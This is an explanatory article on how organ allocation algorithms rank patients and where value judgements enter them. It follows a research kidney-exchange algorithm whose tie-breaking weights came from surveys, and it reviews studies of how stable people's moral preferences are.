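# Public values in organ allocation algorithms: how they are elicited and encoded, and what this teaches about AI

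## How organ allocation algorithms work and where value judgements enter

An organ allocation algorithm is a written set of rules for ranking patients who are waiting for a donated heart, liver, lung or kidney. When an organ becomes available, a computer applies the rules to the waiting list to produce the order in which the patients' hospitals will receive the offer. Much of what goes into the rules is technical, such as blood types, survival statistics and distances. But a rule that gives a liver to the patient closest to death and one that gives it to the patient who would live longest with it can both be medically sound, and they will often pick different people, so someone has to choose between them. Over the past two decades, transplant authorities and researchers have tried several ways of giving patients, professionals and the general public a say in that choice.

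### Why organs are rationed

Patients far outnumber organs. About 100,000 people are on the US waiting list at any one time, most of them in need of a kidney, and US hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). People join and leave the list throughout the year, so the annual total is higher. Hart, Schladt and Snyder, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, counted 167,230 people who were on a list at some point in 2024, against 46,750 transplants that year. More than 5,600 people in the US die on the waiting list each year, according to the fact sheet *National Donate Life Month 2026 Donation & Transplantation Statistics*.

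The UK waiting list is smaller but growing. It had 8,280 active patients at the end of March 2026, up from 6,260 four years earlier, and surgeons carried out 4,602 transplants in the year to that date (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026). In that year, 434 patients died waiting. Another 899 came off the list because their health had deteriorated, and many of them died soon afterwards (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026).

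Organs must also be placed quickly. A heart or a lung keeps for four to six hours outside the body, a liver for eight to twelve and a kidney for 24 to 36, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022). Hart and colleagues found that 29.3% of the kidneys that US teams recovered in 2024 went unused, up from 18.2% in 2013. An allocation rule therefore has to produce a defensible order and find someone to accept the organ while it is still usable.

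### From donor to offer

A patient must first get onto a waiting list, and hospitals differ in whom they accept. When someone dies and can donate, the local organ procurement organization enters the donor's details into the national matching system. The software removes every candidate who could not use the organ, for example because of blood type or size, and ranks the rest. This ranked list, called the match run, differs for each organ from each donor. The procurement organization then offers the organ to the first patient's hospital, where the transplant team must decide quickly. If the team declines, the offer moves to the next patient on the list.

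The algorithm controls the order of offers, but doctors still decide whether to accept them. It also doesn't control what happens before patients join the waiting list. Income, fame and insurance play no part in the ranking, but the National Academies trace much of the inequality in transplantation to earlier problems, such as gaps in access to health care and uneven referral to specialists.

Because people can live with one kidney, a patient may have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. A kidney exchange pools such pairs and looks for swaps, in which the donor from pair 1 gives to the patient in pair 2 and the donor from pair 2 gives to the patient in pair 1. The computer searches for a set of swaps that can all go ahead, usually the set that yields the most transplants, rather than ranking a queue for a single organ. Suppose pair 1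 could swap with pair 2 or pair 3, but not both. Either swap yields two transplants, so choosing between the patients in pairs 2 and 3 requires another criterion.

### Ordered categories and composite scores

There are two main ways to rank candidates for deceased donors' organs. The older one sorts candidates into ordered categories and then ranks them within each category, so nobody in a lower category can rank above anybody in a higher one.

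In *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, Alcorn (2020) explained on behalf of the committee that writes US lung policy how the rules of the time could put less urgent candidates first, because they sorted candidates by geographic zone before considering medical urgency. In his example, candidates A, B and C live at similar distances from the donor hospital, but a zone boundary separates B from A and C. A and C get the offer before B, however ill B is. Age had a similar effect. For lungs from a donor under 18, an 11-year-old generally came ahead of a teenager at a similar distance, whatever the difference in urgency.

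The alternative is a composite score, which the US programme called continuous distribution applied first to lungs, in 2023. Each attribute of a candidate, such as urgency, gets a rating between 0 and 1 from a rating scale. The rating is multiplied by the attribute's weight, which is the most points the attribute can contribute, and the products are added up:

score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + (weight₂ × rating₂) + … + (weightₙ × ratingₙ)

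In this invented example, an algorithm scores three patients on three attributes: urgency (weighted 40), survival after transplant (40), and being hard to match (20). Ada is very ill. Ben is healthier and would do best after a transplant. Carl has antibodies that rule out most donors, so suitable organs seldom become available for him.

| Patient | Urgency rating | Survival rating | Hard-to-match rating | Score at weights 40, 40, 20 | Urgency weight raised to 50 | Hard-to-match weight raised to 30 |
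|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 54 | **63** | 55 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **56** | 60 | 58 |
| Carl | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 52 | 57 | **59** |

Changing the weights can change who comes first, even though the patients and the medical facts about them stay the same. Ben comes first under the original weights. If only the weight on urgency rises, from 40 to anything above 44, Ada overtakes him. If urgency stays at 40 and the weight on being hard to match rises above 28, Carl comes first.

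Ordered categories contain the same kind of judgement in a more extreme form. Sorting by urgency first gives urgency so much weight that no advantage on other factors can make up for even the smallest difference in it. A composite score sets a finite, numerical trade-off that people can dispute.

### Five places where values enter

The weights are the obvious place to look, but they are one of five.

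Committees must decide which attributes count before they can weigh them. Reasonable committees can differ widely, as they have on waiting time. The National Academies describe a US kidney system that ranks candidates primarily by time on the list. The lung committee kept waiting time only as a tiebreaker, partly on the argument that it favours patients who are well enough to wait. Ties were rare under the previous lung score, which ran to 16 decimal places. The committee agreed to give points to candidates who had previously been living donors of any solid organ, but rejected points for candidates whose hospitals were likely to accept an organ offer, partly because it did not want to reinforce poor acceptance habits.

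Setting the rating scales also requires value judgements, although Alcorn treats the scales as a matter for data and calls only the weights "values laden". Data can establish what share of donors a patient's antibodies rule out, but not how many points a patient who can use half of all donors deserves compared with one who can use a tenth. Suppose Carl's rating is 0.70 because he cannot use 70% of donors. If the committee decides instead to give full marks to everyone above 60%, Carl's score rises from 52 to 58 and he passes Ben, even though the weights haven't changed.

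The weights determine how different goods, such as urgency and survival, are traded off against each other, and no clinical trial can show what that trade-off should be.

Urgency and survival are also forecasts, and someone has to choose what to forecast and how far ahead. The old US lung score estimated survival over the first year after transplant, while the score that replaced it in 2023 estimates it over five years. A one-year forecast counts a patient who would live for 13 months the same as one who would live for 20 years. Forecasts can also be wrong for whole groups. Women waiting for a liver in the US are much more likely than men to die on the list. The National Academies say a likely cause is the liver score's use of creatinine, a blood marker that is a poorer guide to kidney function in women.

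Finally, because no score fits every patient, doctors may request exceptions that give a patient extra points. They often do this for children with liver disease and usually succeed, but according to the National Academies such requests are less common for patients who identify as nonwhite. A National Liver Review Board has handled exceptions since 2019 to make them more consistent. The board can only rule on cases that doctors bring to it, so a child's priority depends partly on having a doctor who applies.

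### Equity and utility

Transplant policymakers discuss these choices in terms of utility and equity. Utility means getting the most good from the available organs by saving more lives, adding more years of life and wasting fewer organs. Equity, which some documents call justice, means distributing the chance of a transplant fairly, including to people disadvantaged by biology or geography. The US lung committee divided utility into medical utility and system efficiency. Official US statements of principle call for a balance between equity and utility, but as Alcorn notes, they do not require giving them equal weight.

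The terms "utility" and "equity" are less helpful than they seem when applied to particular attributes, such as priority for the sickest patients. The ethicists Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross, whose proposal for a points system Alcorn quotes, classed medical need under justice. But Alcorn's own legal argument for the same priority is that it makes "the best use of donated organs", which sounds like utility. Similarly, the lung score puts priority for former living donors under "patient access", while in 2012 the ethics committee of the US network classed it as a component of utility. A survey that asked people how much they cared about equity in general would leave most of these questions open. Asking about named attributes or particular patients comes closer to providing the information needed to build a score.

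### What US law requires

Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act in 1984. It requires the health secretary to provide, by contract, for an Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which keeps the national waiting list and the matching system. It also tells the network to take account of the different needs of children. A federal regulation known as the OPTN Final Rule, first issued in 1998, supplies the criteria. Allocation policies must

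- rest on sound medical judgement;
- seek the best use of donated organs;
- avoid wasted organs and futile transplants;
- promote patients' access to transplantation and the efficient placement of organs;
- ignore where a candidate lives or is listed, except as far as the other criteria require.

The rule also calls for rankings from most to least urgent and for distribution over as broad an area as feasible.

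None of these clauses includes a number, and they can conflict. For example, the most urgent candidate may also be the one for whom a transplant is most likely to be futile. The law does rule out some answers. Even if every respondent in a survey wanted local organs to stay with local patients, the network could give points for proximity only as far as efficiency or another criterion justified them. Alcorn accordingly promised that the lung committee would weight travel and proximity only as much as necessary.

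### Who decides

In the United States, committees for each organ draft allocation policy, and the OPTN's board of directors adopts it. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, oversees the network and has some control over its budget. Hospitals pay a fee for each listed patient, which funds policy work. According to an OPTN letter to members (2026), this fee needs federal approval, and the budget must also leave room for projects the health secretary or HRSA orders.

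For more than 35 years a single contractor, the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran almost everything. HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation’s Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System* describes how the agency has broken up that arrangement under a 2023 law, giving the OPTN a board independent of any contractor and dividing the work among several firms. UNOS (2026) reports that it still maintains the matching software, manages the data and runs the review boards that rule on exceptions, under an extension that ends no later than 29 December 2026. It no longer supports the policy committees, and HRSA awarded that work under a new contract in July (HRSA, 2026). A research institute in Minnesota operates the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which does the statistics. Before a committee puts a new rule to public comment, it can ask the registry to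 simulate who would gain and who would lose.

NHS Blood and Transplant, a public body within the health service, holds most of these roles in the UK. It manages the list, runs the matching and sets the allocation policies, with advice from a specialist group for each organ.

### Three ways to ask

"Public values" can mean at least three things in this field, and they carry different authority. A public survey mostly reaches people with no connection to transplantation. A good sample can show what a population thinks, though respondents may never have considered the matter before and have only a minute or so for each answer. A stakeholder exercise consults people the system affects: patients, donor families, surgeons and procurement staff. They know more and have more to gain, and since they usually volunteer, the results depend on who takes part. In deliberation, people give reasons, hear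 objections and revise proposals. This can reveal problems that no questionnaire anticipated, but it gives the most influence to those with the time and standing to keep taking part.

The US lung score combined a stakeholder exercise with deliberation. Anyone who registered an email address could compare pairs of attributes and state which mattered more and by how much. Alcorn argues that patients should be included because they are as capable of value judgements as professionals and have to live with the result. The answers went to a committee, which also considered the priorities implicit in past match runs and the legal requirements. The committee had said beforehand that it would "not be bound to the majority perspective". The 2014 US kidney rules came from a decade of deliberation through proposals, public comment and revision. The UK liver score also came from deliberation, mainly among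 clinicians and statisticians. The weights in these three systems did not come from a survey of the general public. Researchers have built a kidney exchange algorithm whose weights did, but they have run it only in simulation.

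## From survey answers to a kidney exchange algorithm

*Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) presents a proof of concept for a kidney exchange algorithm with survey-based weights. No exchange has deployed it, and the researchers advise against applying their numbers to real patients. It is still worth following in detail because it covers every step from asking strangers what matters to deciding which simulated patients get a kidney. At several points, the researchers had to make choices that the survey answers could not settle.

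### The matching problem

A kidney exchange first draws up a compatibility graph, in which each point represents a patient and their donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a cycle, in which each donor gives to the next patient, so every patient receives a kidney. Exchanges usually cap cycles at two, three or four pairs, because the operations normally happen at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. A chain begins with an altruistic donor who has no paired patient and gives to a stranger. The stranger's donor then gives to someone else, and so on.

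The computer has to pick a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice, since each donor gives only one kidney. Computer scientists write this as an integer program, a maximisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For each possible cycle or chain c, let x(c) be 1 if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(c) be the total points for the transplants in it. Then:

maximise Σ w(c) · x(c)

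subject to: for every pair, the x(c) of all the cycles and chains containing that pair add up to at most 1.

If every transplant is worth one point, the solution is the set of exchanges that yields the most transplants. Finding this set is NP-hard once cycles can include three or more pairs, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. Exchanges therefore use specialised solvers, since the work cannot be done by hand.

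There is often more than one best solution, as in the earlier example where pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or pair 3 but not both. Which patient gets the kidney then depends on the inner workings of the solver. Freedman and colleagues wanted public values to decide such ties.

### Asking what should count

The first step was an online survey about which attributes should matter. The 100 respondents, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new allocation policy. Each named four attributes that the policy "morally ought" to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded attributes that the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility.

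| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, unrelated to kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Age's lead is partly due to the instructions, which mentioned age as an example of an attribute that a policy might consider. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably pushed people towards it. They had chosen age because people often named it in informal trials and because kidney policy already used it to some extent.

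Answers to an open question also reflect what comes to mind more than what people would endorse. Only nine answers favoured counting a criminal record, but the researchers point out that many more people might have said yes if asked directly. The same goes for dependents. People who mentioned them favoured counting them by 18 to 5, yet the researchers kept only the top three categories because of the sharp drop from 44 mentions to 18. The algorithm therefore ignores whether a patient has small children because of the researchers' cutoff rather than any participant's decision.

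The attribute survey was also meant to keep out considerations that people reject on reflection. Most participants did not think race was an acceptable basis for priority. If the patient descriptions had mentioned race, the algorithm could have learned to use it from biased answers. Leaving it out prevents that, though Freedman and colleagues accept that subtler forms of bias could remain.

### Choosing between patients

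The researchers then reduced each category to two values. Patients were either 30 or 70 years old. Before diagnosis they had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. They had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. Combining these values gives eight patient profiles, which make 28 possible pairs.

A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers saw all 28 pairs of patients in random order and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single available kidney. Half of the workers saw each pair with the two patients' positions on the screen reversed. This produced 8,092 comparisons. Participants took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per choice.

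| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | rare | past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | rare | past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
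| 6 | 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | frequent | past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Participants mostly preferred younger patients, but they favoured a 70-year-old with no other disadvantage over a 30-year-old with a history of both heavy drinking and cancer. They also counted heavy drinking against a patient more than past cancer. This may not show much about how people weigh behaviour and illness in general, because the survey used specific examples, five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission, and didn't give the prognosis for either.

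### Turning choices into scores

The last column of the table comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. Every profile i has a score p(i), and the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers profile i to profile j is

P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be fixed at 1.00. The best-fitting scores are then 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

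These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 choices, which is close to the survey but not exact. Under the model, the odds of a beating c equal the odds of a beating b times the odds of b beating c. In the survey, the odds of a beating b are 63 to 37, or about 1.70, and the odds of b beating c are 58 to 42, or about 1.38. Their product implies that about 70 people should prefer a to c, but 72 did. The model has only two free numbers to fit three results, so its predictions miss each result by about one choice.

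In the actual survey, profile 3's score of 0.236 means that about 81% of people would choose profile 1 over it (1.000 / 1.236). Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that builds each profile's score from its attributes, where being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and past cancer by 0.291. The two versions rank all eight profiles identically. Some profiles appear to change rank in the published table only because it lists the attribute-based scores in order of profile number, next to rows sorted by popularity.

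### Why the scores only break ties

The scores may not measure how much each patient matters. If they did, saving a patient with profile 1 would be more than four times as important as saving one with profile 3, and as important as saving 361 patients with profile 8.

But the scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose two patients are alike except that one would live for ten years after a transplant and the other for ten years and a week. Nearly everyone would choose the second patient, so the model would give that patient a far higher score, although hardly anyone thinks the difference is important. Conversely, a profile may win half its comparisons because everyone is indifferent or because people have strong and opposite views. Some of the variation may not reflect moral views at all, since people don't always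 give the same answer when asked twice.

Nor did anyone answer questions about numbers, such as whether to save two patients with profile 1 or three with profile 2. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to let the scores affect how many people receive a kidney. Their algorithm runs in two stages. It first solves the original program with one point per transplant and records the number of patients matched, Q. It then solves a second program, in which s(c) is the sum of the profile scores of the patients who would receive kidneys in c, and n(c) is the number of those patients:

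maximise Σ s(c) · x(c)

subject to: no pair appears in more than one chosen cycle or chain, and

Σ n(c) · x(c) ≥ Q.

The last line prevents the program from giving up a transplant to help a favoured patient. In another of their examples, a patient with blood type AB has a type O donor. This pair could join a two-way swap that would save patient X, or a three-way cycle that would save patients Y and Z. If X has profile 1, Y has profile 2 and Z has profile 5, X would outscore Y and Z combined, by 1.000 to 0.173. Under the two-stage rule, the three-way cycle goes ahead whatever the patients' profiles.

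Most people would probably agree with that rule, but it is a value judgement made by the researchers. It is arguably the most important one in the algorithm, because it takes absolute priority over everything the participants said.

### What changed in simulation

To test the effect of the scores, Freedman and colleagues simulated an exchange modelled on the US one. Pairs joined and left the pool every day for five simulated years. Each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because in practice many fall through when late tests show a problem or a surgeon declines the organ. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with the standard algorithm and 20 times with theirs.

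Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The two-stage rule alone did not guarantee this, since matching different patients now changes who is left to match later. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile, while the one using the scores matched patients with profile 1 nearly twice as often as those with profile 8. It also matched profiles 2 and 3 more often than the standard algorithm did, and profiles 6 and 7 less often.

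Nearly all of this difference affected pairs already at a disadvantage because their blood types make them hard to match. Patients with type O blood can accept only type O kidneys, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. For pairs with a type O patient, a type AB donor or both, the scores based on participants' views about age and drinking substantially raised or lowered the chance of a match. Other pairs did well under either algorithm because there were usually enough kidneys for them, which left few ties to break.

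The researchers also tested whether the size of the scores mattered. They replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 for profile 1 and 0.999 for profile 3 down to 0.993 for profile 8. The results hardly changed, which makes sense if most ties come down to one patient against another, where only the order counts. The sizes can matter when more patients are involved, though such cases evidently made little difference overall. For example, saving two patients with profiles 1 and 8 scores higher than saving two patients with profile 3 under the original scores (1.003 to 0.473), but lower under the evenly spaced ones (1.993 to 1.998).

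This means that misreading choice probabilities as moral importance would do little harm here. It could do more harm in a composite score, where changing the size of a weight can reorder the patients.

### When people disagree

Using the scores to break every tie also means that the majority's preference always wins. The model predicts that about 70% of people would choose profile 3 over profile 2, and the other 30% would choose profile 2. In a straight tie between the two, the algorithm chooses profile 3 every time.

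Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give the minority some influence. She used the same survey answers but fitted a different model, one that economists use to estimate how consumers choose between competing products. It assumes that people have different priorities:

value of a patient = β₁ (if 30 years old) + β₂ (if a rare drinker) + β₃ (if healthy) + random error

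Each person has their own β₁, β₂ and β₃. The model estimates their average and spread across the population, not their values for each participant. It also estimates how strongly they are correlated, for instance whether people who care a lot about age also tend to care about drinking. To do this, it treats each participant's 28 answers as a set, whereas the Bradley-Terry model pooled all the answers as though they came from one typical person.

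Whenever a pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws a random set of β values from the estimated distribution and uses it to rate every patient who could receive that pair's donor kidney. The values represent an opinion within the surveyed population and don't depend on the donor's views. As before, the ratings only break ties between solutions with the most transplants.

Freedman judged the result by each recipient's place in the ranking drawn for their donor's kidney, where 1 was the favourite profile and 8 the least favoured. Over 50 simulated runs, the median average rank was 3.24, compared with 3.66 when the algorithm used the single set of Bradley-Terry scores and 4.06 when it ignored profiles. All three versions matched about 62% of patients.

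The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks. The new algorithm was designed to satisfy the same randomly drawn rankings that were used to evaluate it, which gave it an advantage over algorithms that did not use them. Nobody asked the participants which set of outcomes they preferred.

With the single set of scores, the algorithm matched patients with profile 1 almost every time. With random draws, each profile's match rate fell between its rate under the single scores and the equal rate that results from ignoring profiles. Patients with unpopular profiles therefore had a better chance of a match than under the single scores. However, two identical ties can have different outcomes, and a patient who loses one may find it hard to accept that the computer happened to draw an opinion unfavourable to them.

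Neither algorithm can correct for having unrepresentative respondents. Mechanical Turk workers do not represent the US population, let alone kidney patients. Those in the comparison survey were aged 19 to 70, with an average age of 37, so hardly any can have been as old as the patients they tended to rank lower. Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and give whoever decides access to expert advice. They add that the right mix isn't obvious, because medical training is little help in judging how much a patient's children should count.

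### How working exchanges set their points

Real exchanges also give points to possible transplants, and Freedman and colleagues say committees often set these points in an "opaque" and ad hoc way. This was truer of the US transplant network's exchange in its early years. According to OPTN (2023), a work group first wrote the rules as operational guidelines, which did not require public comment. In 2012 the group began moving them into official policy.

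Woodbury and Stewart set out the case for the last major revision in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (2015). A subcommittee with technical advisers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University had been reviewing a points table that dated from 2006. It had survey responses from 543 transplant professionals, but the questions were about the practical barriers that kept hospitals from entering more pairs, including those they could match internally. To set the points, the network's researchers re-ran 136 past matching runs under 24 points schemes and compared who would have been matched. The proposal then went to public comment, the board approved it in December 2015, and it took effect almost four years later.

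These are the main entries in the resulting table, from OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019):

| Feature of the possible transplant | Points |
|---|---|
| Any match | 100 |
| Patient's antibodies rule out 80–84% of donors | 125 |
| … 95% of donors | 500 |
| … 98% of donors | 1,250 |
| … 100% of donors, after rounding | 2,000 |
| Patient has blood type O | 100 |
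| Patient's own donor has blood type A | 250 |
| Patient's own donor has blood type AB | 500 |
| Patient joined the exchange before turning 18 | 100 |
| Patient has previously donated an organ | 150 |
| Patient and new donor are registered at the same hospital | 75 |
| An earlier blood test found the two acceptable for each other | 75 |
| No mismatch on the main tissue markers | 10 |
| Each day the patient has been in the exchange | 0.07 |
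| Patient's donor has already given a kidney, but the patient never got one | 1,000,000 |

Here the algorithm selects the set of exchanges with the most points, which may not be the set with the most transplants. Excluding waiting time, a type O patient whose antibodies rule out almost every donor, and whose own donor has type A blood, adds 2,450 points, while an easily matched type A patient with a type O donor adds 125. In principle, the algorithm could choose one transplant of the first kind over several of the second, a trade that Freedman and colleagues refused to make.

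The re-runs suggested that such trades would be rare. With the new antibody points, matches for the patients who were hardest to match rose from 22 to 35, while the total fell from 856 to 844. Woodbury and Stewart expected that small loss to reverse over time, since matching hard-to-match patients sooner keeps them from building up in the pool. The re-runs could not test this because they treated each past run separately. They also counted proposed matches, many of which never lead to a transplant.

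As in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the exact numbers mattered little. Alternative scales that gave the hardest-to-match patients 1,000 points or more than 10,000 produced much the same matches as the scale that gave them 2,000. The kidney committee explained that points cannot create compatible donors and can only affect the choice when several solutions are possible.

The committee still had to make value judgements. The share of children matched fell from 1.9% to 0.8% in the re-runs with the new antibody points, mainly because one child who had matched four times under the old rules no longer matched. The committee accepted a small risk to children to help the hardest-to-match patients, and asked for monitoring. The subcommittee had decided against guaranteeing matches within a single hospital. The guarantee might have encouraged hospitals to take part, but would have cut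 total matches by 4.3%.

A patient whose donor has already given a kidney to someone else gets a million points. No other combination of points is likely to come close, so the algorithm will find that patient a kidney if it can. When the committee considered the idea, the network's exchange had never had such a case. Members worried that these patients might hold out for a better kidney, but decided that nobody should have to accept a poor one to keep their priority.

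The subcommittee also considered a system that would look ahead to future matches and learn its points from data to meet the committee's goals. It postponed the idea, partly because it had not yet worked out how policy could explain to patients, with full transparency, how such a system would rank them. Anyone can inspect the published table, although UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* told hospitals that the changes were "behind-the-scenes" and would not be visible in the software. HRSA's *Policies* page lists several later amendments to the kidney exchange rules, the latest from September 2025, but none to the section containing the points.

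The UK exchange is closer to the tie-breaking approach. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs it four times a year, and NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets five goals in strict order. The first is to maximise the number of two-way exchanges, counting three-way exchanges that contain a two-way swap as a fallback. The second is to maximise the total number of transplants. The third and fourth again favour simpler exchanges and ones with a fallback. Points are used only if solutions are still tied on these four goals.

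A UK patient gets 50 points for each previous matching run they have been in, up to 50 for antibodies, up to 15 for a good tissue match and 3 if the two donors are less than 20 years apart in age. Waiting therefore counts most, since someone who has been through two runs has 100 points from waiting alone, more than a newcomer could get from everything else. In the US exchange, by contrast, a year of waiting earns about 26 points, roughly a quarter of what a patient gets for having type O blood.

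Neither exchange gives points for drinking little or for being 30 instead of 70. The patient's age counts only in the US, and only for those who joined as children. Most of the US points compensate patients for being hard to match. The Mechanical Turk participants could not weigh this difficulty because the researchers had excluded attributes already in the US algorithm, and none of the eight profiles included blood type or antibodies.

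## How reliable people's answers are

Freedman and colleagues asked each Mechanical Turk worker about each pair of patients only once, so the answers can't show whether the same person would choose differently a week later or would have preferred not to choose. Several of the same researchers have since gone back to check. If people's answers vary at random, the errors tend to cancel out once enough people respond, but if a question biases everyone in the same direction, the result will be wrong however many people take part.

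### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to up to ten online sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants considered 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least 300 questions. Patients in the first study differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. Patients in the second differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

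Six pairs of patients were repeated in every session, with the side each patient appeared on and the order of their attributes shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three pairs were meant to be easy, with nearly every attribute favouring one patient, and three were meant to be hard. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient was underweight, had a dependent, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. The second was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain twenty years of life.

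The researchers measured response stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often. This share can't fall below 50%, and someone who flipped a coin all 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

On the easy pairs, stability was at least 99%. These are the results for the hard pairs in the second study:

| Hard pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability | Average time for a person's usual choice | Average time for the opposite choice |
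|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

Only one of the hard pairs in the first study really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at 10–18%, though the averages for these four pairs run from 10% to 14%. These rates count how often people depart from their usual choice, so someone with a rate of 14% would contradict themselves about 24% of the time if asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In the second study, only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

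People's answers were less stable when the two patients were closer in total score, which the researchers calculated by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because one easy pair differed on all five attributes.

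That test was slightly circular, because the answers used to fit the model included the ones people had wavered over. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this by leaving out the repeated pairs when they estimated each person's weights, and still found the link. Their study was also much larger, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions and judged patients on eight attributes. On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The rate may be higher in one-off surveys, because the people who stayed may have been more careful than the 823 others who passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions.

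Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap seems small partly because each session had just 60 answers. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 88.6%. The models used to compare different people also drew on all of each person's sessions, which made agreement between people look higher relative to agreement within one person.

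### What wavering does to a survey's result

These figures describe individuals. Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure whether a survey's overall result would change if they ran it again. It could stay about the same even if many people changed their answers.

Suppose 70% of people really favour patient A over patient B, and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. A then gets 64% of the votes (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14), and still wins by a smaller margin. With enough respondents, this kind of error shrinks the gaps between options without changing their order. In a composite score, where the size of the weights also matters, it could still distort the results if people waver more over some attributes than others, because the weights would then shrink unevenly. When the true split is close to even, as it may be for the second hard pair, a small survey could easily show the wrong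 patient ahead.

In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used data from the Duke University group's repeated kidney surveys and tried to improve predictions by adding a measure of stability to a model that pooled all participants. With the most accurate of their three methods, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 91.7% on one dataset and stayed at 90.9% on the other. With the other two methods, it sometimes fell. The test provides little evidence about hard cases, because most of the pairs in the data were random combinations of attributes, many of which were presumably easy.

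### Shortcuts instead of weights

A composite score assumes that people weigh each attribute and add up the results. To find out how people decide, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The interviewers asked which attributes should count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for reasons. People in the earlier research had often wavered over two of these pairs.

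Many interviewees liked the idea of weights but couldn't give precise ones. Half used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple weighing. One thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, because the suffering was enormous in either case. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences, or thought that dependents mattered only if the patient was young. When the attributes they cared about favored different patients, some people went by a single attribute and others tallied points for each patient.

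While explaining their reasoning, four people changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One first dismissed working hours, then treated them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their answers.

The interviews covered only 20 people and three pairs, so they can't show how common each shortcut is. People may also have made their thinking sound tidier than it was, and having to give reasons may have prompted some of the changes of mind. Still, the interviews reveal thinking that choices alone can hide.

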